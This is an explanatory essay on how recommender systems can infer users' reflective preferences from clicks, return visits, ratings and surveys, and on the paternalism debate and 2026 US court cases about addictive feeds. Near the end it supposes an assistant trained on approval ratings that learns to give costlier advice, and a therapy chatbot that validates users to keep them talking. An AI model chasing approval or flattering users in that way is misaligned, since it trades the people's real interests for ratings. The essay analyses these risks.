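The general method is to model how a person with given preferences, beliefs and biases would act, and then calculate which combinations best explain what the person did. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried this on a simulated person who walks through a small town to find food. She ends up at a doughnut shop on two of three trips and at a vegetarian cafe on the other. If we treat her mistakes as random, she seems to prefer doughnuts. But she may have present bias, and set out for the cafe only to give in when she passes the doughnut shop. When the model allows for this, the same three trips give a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe.

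That is only slightly better than even, and it rises if the designer assumes that people make fewer random mistakes. The strength of the assumed bias matters too. In the earlier example of watching clips, evening choices show only that a user's beta multiplied by the next day's tiredness is 5.6, so a platform has to assume one to work out the other:

| Assumed beta | Implied tiredness | Worth on reflection of a session with pleasure 6 |
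|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 8 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | −5.2 |

All three rows predict the same evening choices. A designer who assumes no bias will serve clips the user regrets, and one who assumes too much bias will withhold clips she wants on reflection.

Observing people avoid temptation helps a system infer their reflective preferences. In another of Evans and colleagues' examples, a person takes a longer route to the cafe that doesn't pass the doughnut shop. A love of doughnuts can't easily explain the detour, just as a love of Instagram can't easily explain a screen-time limit. But a false belief might explain it. If the longer route passes a noodle shop, the person may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

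Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain such routes. When people knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen her go to the cafe before, they rated explanations involving temptation highest. The method's inferences therefore resemble those people make about one another, but both could be wrong about what someone wants.

### The timing of return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look at when people come back to a platform instead of what they do while they are there. They assume that an impulsive pull brings people back soon and then fades, while the benefit of a useful session keeps bringing them back for longer. They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. With the symbols simplified, a user's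 rate of visits at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t'<t}\left(a_{t'}\,k_1 e^{-k_1(t-t')} + b_{t'}\,k_2 e^{-k_2(t-t')}\right), \qquad k_1 > k_2.$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which she would visit anyway, and the sum runs over her earlier visits. A visit at time $t'$ directly triggers, on average, $a_{t'}$ further visits through impulse and $b_{t'}$ through its usefulness. The impulse effect fades at rate $k_1$ and the usefulness effect at rate $k_2$.

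Suppose the rates are 4 and 1 per day. A session of celebrity gossip has $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.1$, and a session of tutorials has $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$. Each triggers half a return visit on average, so counting return visits wouldn't distinguish them. But 77 per cent of the visits that gossip triggers come within twelve hours, compared with 49 per cent for tutorials.

To turn this into recommendations, the platform describes each item by a list of numbers, which Agarwal and colleagues assume it already knows. Each user has two unknown lists of the same length, one for what tempts her and one for what is useful to her. The better the items in a session match one of her lists on average, the larger the corresponding value, $a$ or $b$. The platform estimates both lists from the timing of her visits, then ranks items by the usefulness list alone.

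Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only one pair of lists fits a given pattern of visit rates, and that estimates approach the true lists as data accumulate. The proof mainly uses the fact that a sum of two exponential curves with different rates can be split in only one way. If sessions vary enough, the platform can then work out how much each content feature adds to each curve.

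One condition is that what the user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before. Ordinary recommender systems break this condition because they use her history to choose items. If a platform shows more gossip to people who have been visiting often, frequent visits lead to gossip as well as gossip leading to frequent visits, and the method may fail to separate the two effects. Showing some items at random, as the researchers did in their tests, would help.

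Those tests used an artificial user whose visits followed the model. Ranking by the estimated usefulness list gave the user the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by the sum of both lists, a proxy for engagement, gave little more than half as much once the lists conflicted even slightly. When impulse and usefulness faded at the same rate, the estimates of both lists were very inaccurate.

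The method also needs a lot of data. In the test that varied the rates of fading, each estimate used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions from a single user. Someone who visited ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Using fewer sessions gives larger errors. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, but this works only if those people also want similar things.

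A more basic problem is that the proof separates a fast effect from a slow one but doesn't establish that the slow one is usefulness. The effect of habit can also be slow, as the lasting effect of the payments in Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggests. If the slow effect is mostly habit, the method will rank the most habit-forming content highest. It may also undervalue a video on how to fix a tap, because viewers have no reason to come back once the tap works.

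Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction and that people may keep returning to a platform even when it doesn't serve their goals. They still expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide than engagement, and cite evidence that usefulness and retention tend to go together. Nobody had tested the method on real users when the paper was published.

### Retention as a goal

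Companies can also aim for return visits without trying to separate the reasons for them. To choose goals for the Pinterest system described earlier, engineers studied people who had been active on no more than one day a week for two weeks. Over the next two weeks, about 4 per cent of them became active on at least three days a week. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, people who saved posts or explored related ones in depth were more likely to become more active. People who skimmed many topics were less likely to, once the engineers allowed for how much they had seen. The engineers' model had modest accuracy. Given one person who became more active and one who didn't, it would pick the right one 65 to 70 per cent of the time.

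The engineers then rewarded recommendations that led to saves, downloads or screenshots later in the session. They also penalized posts that people opened and abandoned almost at once. In tests lasting three to four weeks, the reward for deeper sessions raised the number of people using Pinterest each week by about 0.1 per cent.

The engineers also found a mistake by tracking retention. The first version of the penalty counted any post that someone left within a second, and the overall figures for the home feed improved. Over a longer period, though, less frequent users became less engaged and returned less often. They shortened the limit to half a second for those users, and the decline disappeared.

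All of these measures record behaviour, so they can't show whether people were glad to have come back. The engineers reason that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, longer sessions to faster returns, and faster returns to retention. They found that people typically came back about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones, though they acknowledge this is only a correlation. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, an impulsive pull would produce quick returns, so the same finding could count against the content.

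Habit can also raise retention even when the feed is no more valuable to users. A feed that leaves people wanting more could win a retention test partly by strengthening their habits. The assumption behind a retention goal is that people return because earlier visits were worth it. When that assumption is false, the platform rewards habit, or the mistaken hopes of naive users, and its retention figures look the same as if the visits had been worthwhile.

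### Comparing choices with ratings

*Recommendation and Temptation* uses ratings to interpret choices. Each item has some enrichment $u$, which is what the user would like to get from it, and some temptation $v$, which is its immediate appeal. Both influence what she chooses and how she rates it afterwards, but with different weights:

$$\text{choice score} = w_C\,u + (1-w_C)\,v, \qquad \text{rating score} = w_R\,u + (1-w_R)\,v.$$

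The user takes the option with the highest choice score, which may be outside the platform. The key assumption is that $w_R$ is larger than $w_C$, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

Suppose $w_C$ is 0.25 and $w_R$ is 0.75, and a video has a choice score of 6 and a rating score of 4. Solving the two equations gives an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 7, so either score alone would overstate how worthwhile the video is. If $w_C$ and $w_R$ were equal, the two equations would have the same left-hand side and ratings would add no information.

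The assumption that ratings are more reflective than choices also determines which quantity counts as enrichment. Without it, we could swap $u$ and $v$, replace each weight $w$ with $1-w$, and get the same two scores. If people rate more impulsively than they choose, which is possible when a rating takes one tap, the method could label temptation as enrichment and recommend more of it.

Even when ratings are more reflective, the weights on enrichment and temptation matter. If the platform wrongly assumed that ratings reflect enrichment alone, it would estimate the video's enrichment at 4 and rank it above a video with an enrichment of 3.5 and a temptation of 4, which has a rating score of only about 3.6. The estimation method has to infer the weights from patterns across many users and items. Ratings also can't correct a false belief that lasts until after the person has rated, but hindsight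 feedback would help in that case.

Knowing how enriching each item is doesn't settle what to recommend, because people may not choose it. One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, and returned the DVD unwatched four months later. He or she finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. The method therefore compares items by the enrichment a person can expect once the platform recommends them:

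$$P(\text{chosen})\,u_{\text{item}} + \big(1-P(\text{chosen})\big)\,u_{\text{alternative}}.$$

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Recommendation | Enrichment | Chance that she chooses it | Expected enrichment if the alternative is worth 2 | Expected enrichment if the alternative is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding documentary | 10 | 20% | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Popular science video | 6 | 70% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
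| Cat video | 1 | 90% | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The best recommendation for someone who would otherwise scroll aimlessly is the popular science video. For a student who would otherwise revise for an exam, it is the documentary, mainly because she will probably ignore it and go back to her books. The paper proves that recommending the item with the highest expected enrichment in each round is also the best strategy overall, if the platform knows everything except the user's current alternative. In practice, the platform would have to ask people how worthwhile their alternatives are.

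In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, this strategy gave people more enrichment than ranking by clicks, by ratings, by enrichment alone or by temptation alone. This held even when the system had to estimate enrichment and temptation from past behaviour. When the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept people away from those alternatives.

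The researchers also used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It doesn't record which films were recommended to people or which ones they passed over, so they simulated both. They fitted their model on the assumption that ratings reflected only enrichment, then used it to simulate how people would respond to different recommendations. Their strategy again did best. This shows that the strategy works well if the model is right, but it doesn't test whether the method can separate what real people find enriching from what tempts them.

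### One trusted signal

A platform may also have one signal that it trusts more than the others. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020), Milli, Belli and Hardt treat the value of a post to a user as a hidden quantity that influences likes, clicks, shares and other actions. They show that a platform can work out what these actions reveal about value if it knows, for just one signal, the probability that the user valued the post given that signal. One candidate, according to *Recommendation and Temptation*, is a "show me less of this" button.

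A simplified example shows how one signal can be enough. Suppose people valued none of the posts on which they pressed the button and 60 per cent of the rest. They liked 5 per cent of the first group and 26 per cent of the second. If likes depend only on whether the person valued the post, people must like 5 per cent of the posts they don't value and 40 per cent of the posts they do, since $0.6 \times 40 + 0.4 \times 5 = 26$. A like is therefore good evidence of value. If people reply to 10 per cent of posts in both groups, replies are no evidence of value, and the platform shouldn't rank by them.

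Milli, Belli and Hardt applied their method to millions of Twitter users and examined qualitatively how well it captured value. Its results depend on the trusted signal. People probably won't press "show me less" on clips they regret only later, just as they probably won't block or report them. If this button were the trusted signal, the platform would count many regretted clips as valued and then misread the other signals too. A signal from a calmer moment, such as a list of topics the user chose in advance, might work better for impatient choices.

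### Small amounts of survey data

Many platforms ask some users how satisfied they are, but surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys mainly to decide how much to trust engagement. A platform should rely on engagement less if changes that lengthen sessions tend to lower satisfaction, but can use its behavioural data more fully if the two rise together.

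They also show how answers after individual sessions could reveal more about the content. In the discussion of their browsing model, two feeds produced exactly the same mix of session lengths although one was worth 2 to the user and the other nothing. The average benefit at each session length tells them apart:

| Session length | Feed with span 0.8 and moreishness 0.75 | Feed with span 0.75 and moreishness 0.8 |
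|---|---|---|
| 1 item | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 items | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 20 items | 5.2 | −3.2 |

A long session on the better feed usually means that the user stayed interested and so benefited more, while on the worse feed it usually means that she had trouble leaving. More generally, the paper's Theorem 5.1 shows that the benefit eventually rises with session length when span exceeds moreishness, and eventually falls when moreishness exceeds span. If the benefit rises at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish, and the platform might help people stop sooner.

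A platform could also ask people how much they want to use it and compare their answers with how much they actually use it. If people want to watch 5 items but watch 9, the 4 unwanted items imply a moreishness of 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing unwanted use, because people who never visit have no unwanted use.

These methods assume that people's answers match what they would think on reflection. If everyone overstates the value of a session by the same amount, the measured relationship between benefit and session length will stay the same. But people who have just spent an hour watching clips may be more absorbed in them, or may want to justify the time. If answers become more generous as sessions get longer, a feed that is merely hard to stop watching could appear to benefit people. Asking the next day might reduce this problem.

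Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest some evidence that designers can gather without asking users questions. If many people leave as soon as a reminder interrupts them, or if autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the content is probably moreish. Other warnings would be a rise in the number of people who add reminders to their own feeds, or longer sessions among active users while fewer people visit at all. These conclusions rely on the designer's view of what each feature does, and Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the conclusions "cannot be inferred from data alone". Someone might also leave at a reminder because she finds it annoying.

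A more ambitious use of surveys is to rank posts by the answers. In the simulated feed from the Twitter audit, people had answered a question about every tweet, which would be impossible on a whole platform. A real system would have to train a model on a sample of answers to predict the rest. Its designers would have to assume that people who skip surveys want the same things as similar people who answer them. If busy or unhappy users rarely respond, the ranking will mostly reflect the preferences of everyone else.

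### What users can do

Users can influence what a system infers about them by refusing things they would enjoy now but don't want more of. Shirali's model shows how far ahead they have to plan for this to be worthwhile. In its music example, a user wants calm music for work, but the algorithm keeps recommending a distracting singer.

Suppose calm music is worth $r_c$ to her, the singer is worth $r_s$, and she gives each later recommendation $\gamma$ times the weight of the one before. If she always accepts the singer, she gets $r_s$ every time, worth $r_s/(1-\gamma)$ in total. If she refuses, she gets nothing now and calm music from then on, worth $\gamma r_c/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing is better if $\gamma r_c > r_s$, which Shirali writes as

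$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_c}{r_c - r_s}.$$

The left-hand side is roughly how many recommendations ahead she considers. The condition applies when other users' tastes lead the algorithm to favour the singer. If enough people prefer calm music, as she does, they can refuse the singer often enough that the algorithm recommends calm music from the start.

The paper then adds a button that signals disinterest at a small cost $c$. This lets her tell the algorithm what she wants while still accepting the singer some of the time, so she gives up less. The condition becomes

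$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_c - (\ell r_s - c)}{r_c - r_s},$$

where $\ell$ is the time she spends on calm music divided by the time she spends on the singer. In the earlier example she stayed for four tracks of calm music and ten of the singer, so $\ell$ is 0.4. If calm music is worth 10 and the click costs 1, she needs to look this far ahead:

| Value of the singer to her | Recommendations ahead, without the button | With the button |
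|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 10 | 7.4 |

(One corollary in the paper assigns the strategies of far-sighted and short-sighted users differently, but its main theorem agrees with these figures.)

She has to look furthest ahead when the two kinds of music are worth nearly the same to her, which is also when she loses least by giving in. The button helps less as the singer becomes more distracting. If the singer kept her listening for 40 tracks instead of ten, and was worth 8, even a free button would reduce how far ahead she has to look only from 5 recommendations to 4.6. With ten tracks, a free button would reduce it to 3.4.

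Shirali suggests that a therapy chatbot could create a similar problem. If it validates whatever people say, they may talk to it for longer but progress more slowly. A patient who wants a more challenging conversation would have to turn down the comforting one, possibly at a time when she most wants comfort.

In this model, the algorithm learns what people want on reflection because system 2 makes every decision to accept or refuse. The model also assumes that users know what is good for them. A real user may accept a recommendation on impulse, or autoplay may start the singer's next song before she decides. The algorithm would then wrongly infer that she is a fan who wants to hear the singer, and her occasional refusals might not be enough to correct the error.

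## Is the later, reflective judgement the right one to serve?

There are good reasons to favour people's reflective judgements over their impulses, but nobody has shown that reflection is always right. Correcting a choice is easier to defend when the person was wrong about what she was choosing than when she knew the facts and wanted different things at different times.

The methods described so far all assume that one judgement is the true one. Kleinberg and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They acknowledge that we could describe a person in conflict with herself as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat system 2's as the "actual" ones. If we judged the same browsing sessions by system 1's preferences, making a feed more moreish could count as an improvement.

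### The case for the long-run view

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, argue for measuring welfare by "long-run utility", which means setting beta to 1, as if the person were deciding well in advance. By this measure, a session of clips with a pleasure of 6 and a tiredness of 8 is worth −2, so the present-biased user is better off without it. They admit that economists have not agreed on a criterion for welfare, and they recommend checking whether a conclusion also holds under other criteria. Earlier work judged a change from the person's perspective at every date and called it an improvement only if it was better from at least one date and worse from none. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that the two approaches often lead to the same conclusion.

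In the clip example, suppose a platform must either offer the clips on each of the next 30 evenings or never offer them. On the first evening, the user values that night's session at 0.4 and each of the other 29 at −1.4, because the pleasure and tiredness of those sessions both lie in the future. The month is therefore worth 0.4 − 29 × 1.4 = −40.2 to her, so she would rather have no clips at all, even when she is most tempted. The same is true on every later evening except the last. She would most like clips tonight and none afterwards, but tomorrow she will want the same thing again.

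This is a strong argument for the long-run view in recommender systems, because a ranking algorithm applies the same policy every night, while a user acting on impulse wants only one session.

People's choices in the moment are also unlikely to reveal a steady lack of concern for the future. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that someone who steadily cared 1 per cent less about each day than the day before would give a year from now only 2.6 per cent of today's weight, and nobody is that impatient. The steadily impatient user in the earlier comparison, whose delta was 0.7 a day, would be far more extreme, giving next week about 8 per cent of today's weight. If a real person seems to care much less about tomorrow than today, she probably has present bias, or the platform has overestimated how tired she will be.

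Supporters of the long-run view also point out that people will give up money to limit their own behaviour, and often regret giving in to temptation. But O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that some apparent commitments have other causes. Someone who keeps buying small bags of crisps may be trying to limit how many she eats, or she may wrongly expect each time that she won't want many. Ericson and Laibson add that people can prioritise the present without wanting to restrict themselves.

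Consumers are sometimes too farsighted and later regret it, according to research by Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan cited in Rizzo and Whitman's *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009). Someone who plans a month of documentaries and early nights may later wish she had had more fun. Her plan and her later judgement are both reflective, so a system meant to serve her reflective preferences still has to choose between them.

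### Ranking options only where choices agree

One way to avoid taking sides is to rank options only when all of a person's choices agree. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that option X is better than option Y for someone if she never chooses Y when X is available. They treat the time of the choice, the default and the way the options are presented as "ancillary conditions", which may affect her choice without changing the options.

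For the present-biased user, whose tiredness is 8, this gives an answer for some sessions but not others:

| Pleasure of the session | Choice the day before | Choice in the evening | Which is better for her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5.6 | Not watching | Not watching | Not watching |
| Between 5.6 and 8 | Not watching | Watching | No ranking |
| Above 8 | Watching | Watching | Watching |

The session in the example has a pleasure of 6, so the criterion doesn't rank it. The other two users would choose the session at both times, so watching is better for them. The unranked range shrinks as present bias weakens, and with a beta of 0.95 it would run only from 7.6 to 8.

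Bernheim and Rangel describe arguments for both sides. The choice made the day before may be the better guide because the temptation is still too distant to weaken the person's self-control. The evening choice may be better because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them, and think about it too abstractly from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the pattern of choices can't show which is right.

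Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking the user which of her choices she wants to count would not settle the question, because she would have to answer before the evening, and her answer would be another choice made in advance. This weakens the argument from screen-time limits. A limit shows what a person wants when she sets it, but not whether that should outweigh what she wants later.

Their criterion also says less about consequences that are further away. For someone with beta–delta preferences, they prove (Theorem 4) that a plan $c'$ is better than a plan $c''$ only if

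$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} (\beta\delta)^{k-1} u(c'_k) \;>\; u(c''_1) + \beta \sum_{k=2}^{T} \delta^{k-1} u(c''_k),$$

where $u(c_k)$ is the utility of what she gets in period $k$. The right-hand side is the usual value of a plan to a present-biased person. The left-hand side applies beta again in every period, because she might make the decision in daily steps and face a new temptation at each one.

Suppose beta is 0.95 a day, delta is 1, and she can have either a pleasure worth 1 now or a benefit in 30 days. The benefit is better for her only if it is worth more than about 4.7, since $0.95^{30}$ is about 0.21. The pleasure is better only if the benefit is worth less than about 1.05. Between those values, the criterion doesn't rank the two options, even though her bias is small. A platform that followed it would get little guidance on whether to help a student revise for an exam next month.

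### Which choices to leave out

Bernheim and Rangel therefore consider leaving some choices out. Their clearest reason is that the person misunderstood her options. If a customer buys a television because an assistant falsely told her it was 8K, her purchase doesn't show that she prefers that set to the others. We can ignore the purchase without deciding whether her patient or impatient self is the real one. Hindsight training therefore has a firmer basis when it corrects false beliefs than when it overrules an impulse.

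They extend the argument to addiction. Citing neuroscience, they argue that repeated use of an addictive drug disrupts the brain's ability to predict rewards around cues associated with it. Choices made around those cues therefore rest on faulty predictions, and choices made in advance are a better guide. The same argument would apply to a feed only if the feed disrupted people's predictions in a similar way, which the experiments with screen-time limits didn't test.

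They also consider counting only decisions that settle everything at once, rather than in stages, because each such decision reflects a single point of view. For someone dividing a budget over time, the best plan is then the one she prefers at the start. If the first period is short, this is close to the long-run view.

However, the early plan has an advantage for a rather technical reason, which doesn't show that it is wiser. Only the person at the start can choose between plans that differ in the first period. We can't observe what she would later choose about that period, so no later choice can contradict hers. This reasoning also doesn't settle a yes-or-no choice about tonight's clips, which she could make once and for all either the day before or that evening.

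### Is there a consistent self underneath?

The long-run view assumes that people have consistent preferences that impulses and mistakes hide. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists have no good reason to assume this. They use "preference purification" to mean trying to work out what someone would choose without errors of reasoning. They say this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

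In one experiment, students who were given a coffee mug and then had the chance to sell it typically valued it at $7.12, while those who chose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, since both groups would leave with either a mug or the money, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Better reasoning may not remove such inconsistencies. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cream cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes but also perfect information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much healthier the fruit is, but he may still have no answer to how much pleasure is worth how much health. If so, he has no hidden preference for the cafeteria to find, and he makes no mistake by taking whichever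 is more prominent.

They don't think dividing the mind into two systems solves this problem. In the psychological theories that use this division, the slow system evolved later, often supports the fast one, and may not be able to form a complete set of preferences alone. Kleinberg and colleagues don't rely on these theories, but their model still gives system 2 a definite value for each item and a definite point at which it has had enough. If a user has no settled view of how many clips are too many, the number of unwanted clips in their model is not well defined for her.

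Infante and colleagues make an exception for cases such as two energy companies selling the same product, where someone who pays more has made a mistake. The shopping assistants' customers were in a similar position, because a product either met their requirement or didn't. Infante and colleagues also think a two-system model may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Someone who keeps breaking her own screen-time limit may be a milder case. But many choices between posts involve no plan.

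A more recent article, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends preference purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. The article argues that purification needs only the structural kind and so doesn't require a perfect reasoner inside anyone's head. This answers the psychological objection, but there may still be several ways to make the same attitudes fit together. The students could become consistent by valuing the mug at $3.12, $7.12 or something in between.

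Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest version, which they call regularisation. An economist adjusts inconsistent choices to fit a useful model, without claiming to have found what people really want. The designer of a feed could likewise describe the feed's estimates of usefulness as a workable summary of users' behaviour. That would be more honest, but it would make it harder to justify overruling users on the grounds that the estimates reflect their true preferences.

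### Mistakes in reflective judgements

People's plans and later judgements also depend partly on when they make them. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose unhealthy ones in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than after lunch. The time of delivery didn't explain the difference. Someone who chooses next week's feed settings at midnight may likewise choose ones that suit her at midnight.

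Questions can direct people's attention too. According to Infante and colleagues, people judging how satisfied they are with their lives can give more weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. Asking people in a survey whether an hour on Instagram was well spent may remind them of what else they could have done, while asking whether they enjoyed talking to their friends may have the opposite effect. People may also give the answer they think they ought to, such as that they would like more news and less gossip.

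Judgements made afterwards also depend on memory. Experienced utility is the sum of how good or bad each moment feels at the time, while remembered utility is how good or bad the whole episode seems when the person looks back. The two can rank the same evenings differently. Suppose a user spends an hour online one evening, and her mood in each ten-minute period is 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and −2, which adds up to 18. On another evening she spends only half an hour online, and her mood is 1, 1 and 3, which adds up to 5. If she judges an evening mainly by how it ended, she will remember the second as better.

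A feed trained on the ratings she gives the next morning could then improve its score by saving the best clip for last, without making the rest of the evening any better. Asking her about each moment would avoid this problem but bring back the momentary feedback that hindsight was supposed to correct. Bernheim and Rangel note that economists also doubt whether they can measure true well-being separately from choice.

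### Good advice with a bad result

Hindsight feedback can also suffer from outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person could have known at the time. For example, an assistant advises a traveller to take a cheap train with a connection instead of a more expensive direct one. Nine times out of ten, she makes the connection and saves $50. One time in ten she misses it and ends up $100 worse off. On average, the advice is worth

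$$0.9 \times 50 - 0.1 \times 100 = 35 \text{ dollars}.$$

A traveller who misses the connection will probably give the advice a thumbs-down, even though it was good advice. This wouldn't matter if each rating matched what the traveller gained or lost, because the ratings would average out to a gain of $35. But a thumbs-up for saving $50 counts as much as a thumbs-down for losing $100. If travellers rate only by results, the cheap train gets 90 per cent approval, while the direct train, which disappoints nobody, could get 100 per cent. An assistant trained to maximize approval would learn to recommend the direct train and cost travellers an average of $35 each.

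The same kind of rating can reward bad advice. Suppose travel insurance costs $20, and 2 per cent of travellers have a problem that would cost them $3,000 without it. Skipping the insurance leaves travellers $40 worse off on average, since 2 per cent of $3,000 is $60, but 98 per cent of them will be glad they saved the $20.

Waiting longer for feedback wouldn't fix this, because each traveller sees only one result however long she waits. A simulator could help by showing an evaluator many possible results of the same advice and how likely each is, so that the evaluator judges the advice rather than one traveller's luck. This would work only if the simulator got the rare bad results about right.

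### The objection to paternalism

Even if reflective judgements were reliable, a company or government might not know enough to act on them. Rizzo and Whitman discuss a newer form of paternalism, which aims to help people by their own standards rather than override their wishes for moral or religious reasons, as older forms did. They argue that helping people this way requires knowing their true preferences, how large each bias is, what they already do to control themselves, how their biases interact, whether help will weaken their self-control, and how all of this varies between people. They also argue that policymakers who lack this knowledge will tend to substitute their own preferences.

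Variation between people is a problem even in the clip example, where three users left identical records. If a platform hid the clips from everyone, each present-biased user would gain 2 on the long-run view, while each unbiased user who tires less would lose 0.4. If these were the only two kinds of user and their gains and losses counted equally, hiding the clips would do more good than harm when more than one user in six was biased. Evening clicks don't show whether the share is that high. The unbiased users might also object to losing something they enjoy just because other people can't stop.

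People's existing efforts to control themselves make this harder. In *Against the New Paternalism*, Whitman criticises economists who treat overindulgence as harm that a person does to her future self, as a polluting factory harms its neighbours. He argues that they favour some of a person's interests over others without justification, and overlook the bargains she may make with herself. For instance, a user may allow herself clips on Fridays in return for early nights during the week. A platform with data only on the long Friday session could wrongly treat it as a lapse and hide the clips, which might remove the reward that made the early nights bearable.

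Rizzo and Whitman also question whether changing one's mind as temptation approaches is always a bias. Their later book, *Escaping Paternalism* (2019), argues that the evidence for biased preferences is often flawed, incomplete or misinterpreted. According to Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 2*, they suggest that people's sense of time may not match the calendar, which could make their plans look inconsistent. That might explain why plans change, but it wouldn't help someone who dislikes the result and wants to stop.

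The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more optimistic that behavioural policy can overcome these problems, but Rizzo and Whitman dispute this in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*. Platforms know far more than governments about what each person does, and can treat users differently, but they still face the inversion problem.

A feed has to put something first, so a platform can't stay neutral by doing nothing. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler make this point about cafeterias, where the order of the food affects what people choose. But a platform can let users decide how it ranks posts for them. For example, it could offer limits, a choice of topics, or a choice between ranking by predicted clicks and ranking by stated preferences. This is the most promising reply to the paternalism objection, because the platform doesn't have to decide for everyone which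 judgement is right. Infante and colleagues similarly suggest valuing people's opportunities to choose, without asking whether their choices come from consistent preferences.

The details of these controls still affect which judgement the platform follows. If a user can switch off a limit at midnight with one tap, the platform follows her midnight judgement, but if the change takes effect the next day, it follows her earlier one. A platform could let her choose the delay, though she would again be making that choice in advance. It would also need a default for people who never open the settings.

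Letting users choose their own objectives works less well when they have false beliefs. Someone who mistakes flattery for good advice will choose the flattering assistant, and letting her choose respects her preference but doesn't correct her mistake. If she asks about a quarrel, telling her the other person's side may help her more than overriding her setting, and it still leaves the decision to her.

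### What US courts have decided

Two American cases decided in 2026 concern features that keep young people online. Both involved narrower legal questions than whether people's impulses or their reflective judgements show what is good for them.

On 5 August, the federal judge Edward Davila refused to block key parts of SB 976, a California law on "addictive feeds". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* that the law bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing what to put in a feed is speech protected by the First Amendment.

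Davila agreed that moderating content can be expressive, since banning posts about self-harm involves a value judgement. But he held that an algorithm expresses no view about cats when it shows someone cat videos because it predicts she will watch them. He called a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

Although this sounds like revealed preference, Davila was deciding whether the feed is speech, not whether it is good for its users. A feed can reflect what holds a teenager's attention and still show her more of it than she would choose in advance. The law gives the decision to parents, whose judgement may differ from both the teenager's impulses and her own plans. The ruling was also preliminary. Davila found only that the companies were unlikely to win their First Amendment challenge.

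In the other case, a Los Angeles jury found in March for a plaintiff known as K.G.M., who blamed social media for anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia in childhood. Computer Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future* reports that the jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their apps. The award was $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay two thirds. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

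K.G.M.'s case focused on design features, such as endless scrolling and constant notifications, rather than on particular posts. This made it harder for the companies to rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. About 1,600 plaintiffs have brought similar claims, and the verdict may influence a wider settlement. Meta and Google are appealing.

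A jury can find that careless design made a child ill without deciding which of her preferences were the real ones, because depression is bad for her on almost any view of welfare. Both cases also concern minors, whose choices courts and parents override in many other areas. Bernheim and Rangel likewise regard young children's decisions as an unreliable guide to their welfare. Neither case settles what a platform should do for an adult who enjoys an hour of clips tonight but would have chosen yesterday not to watch them.
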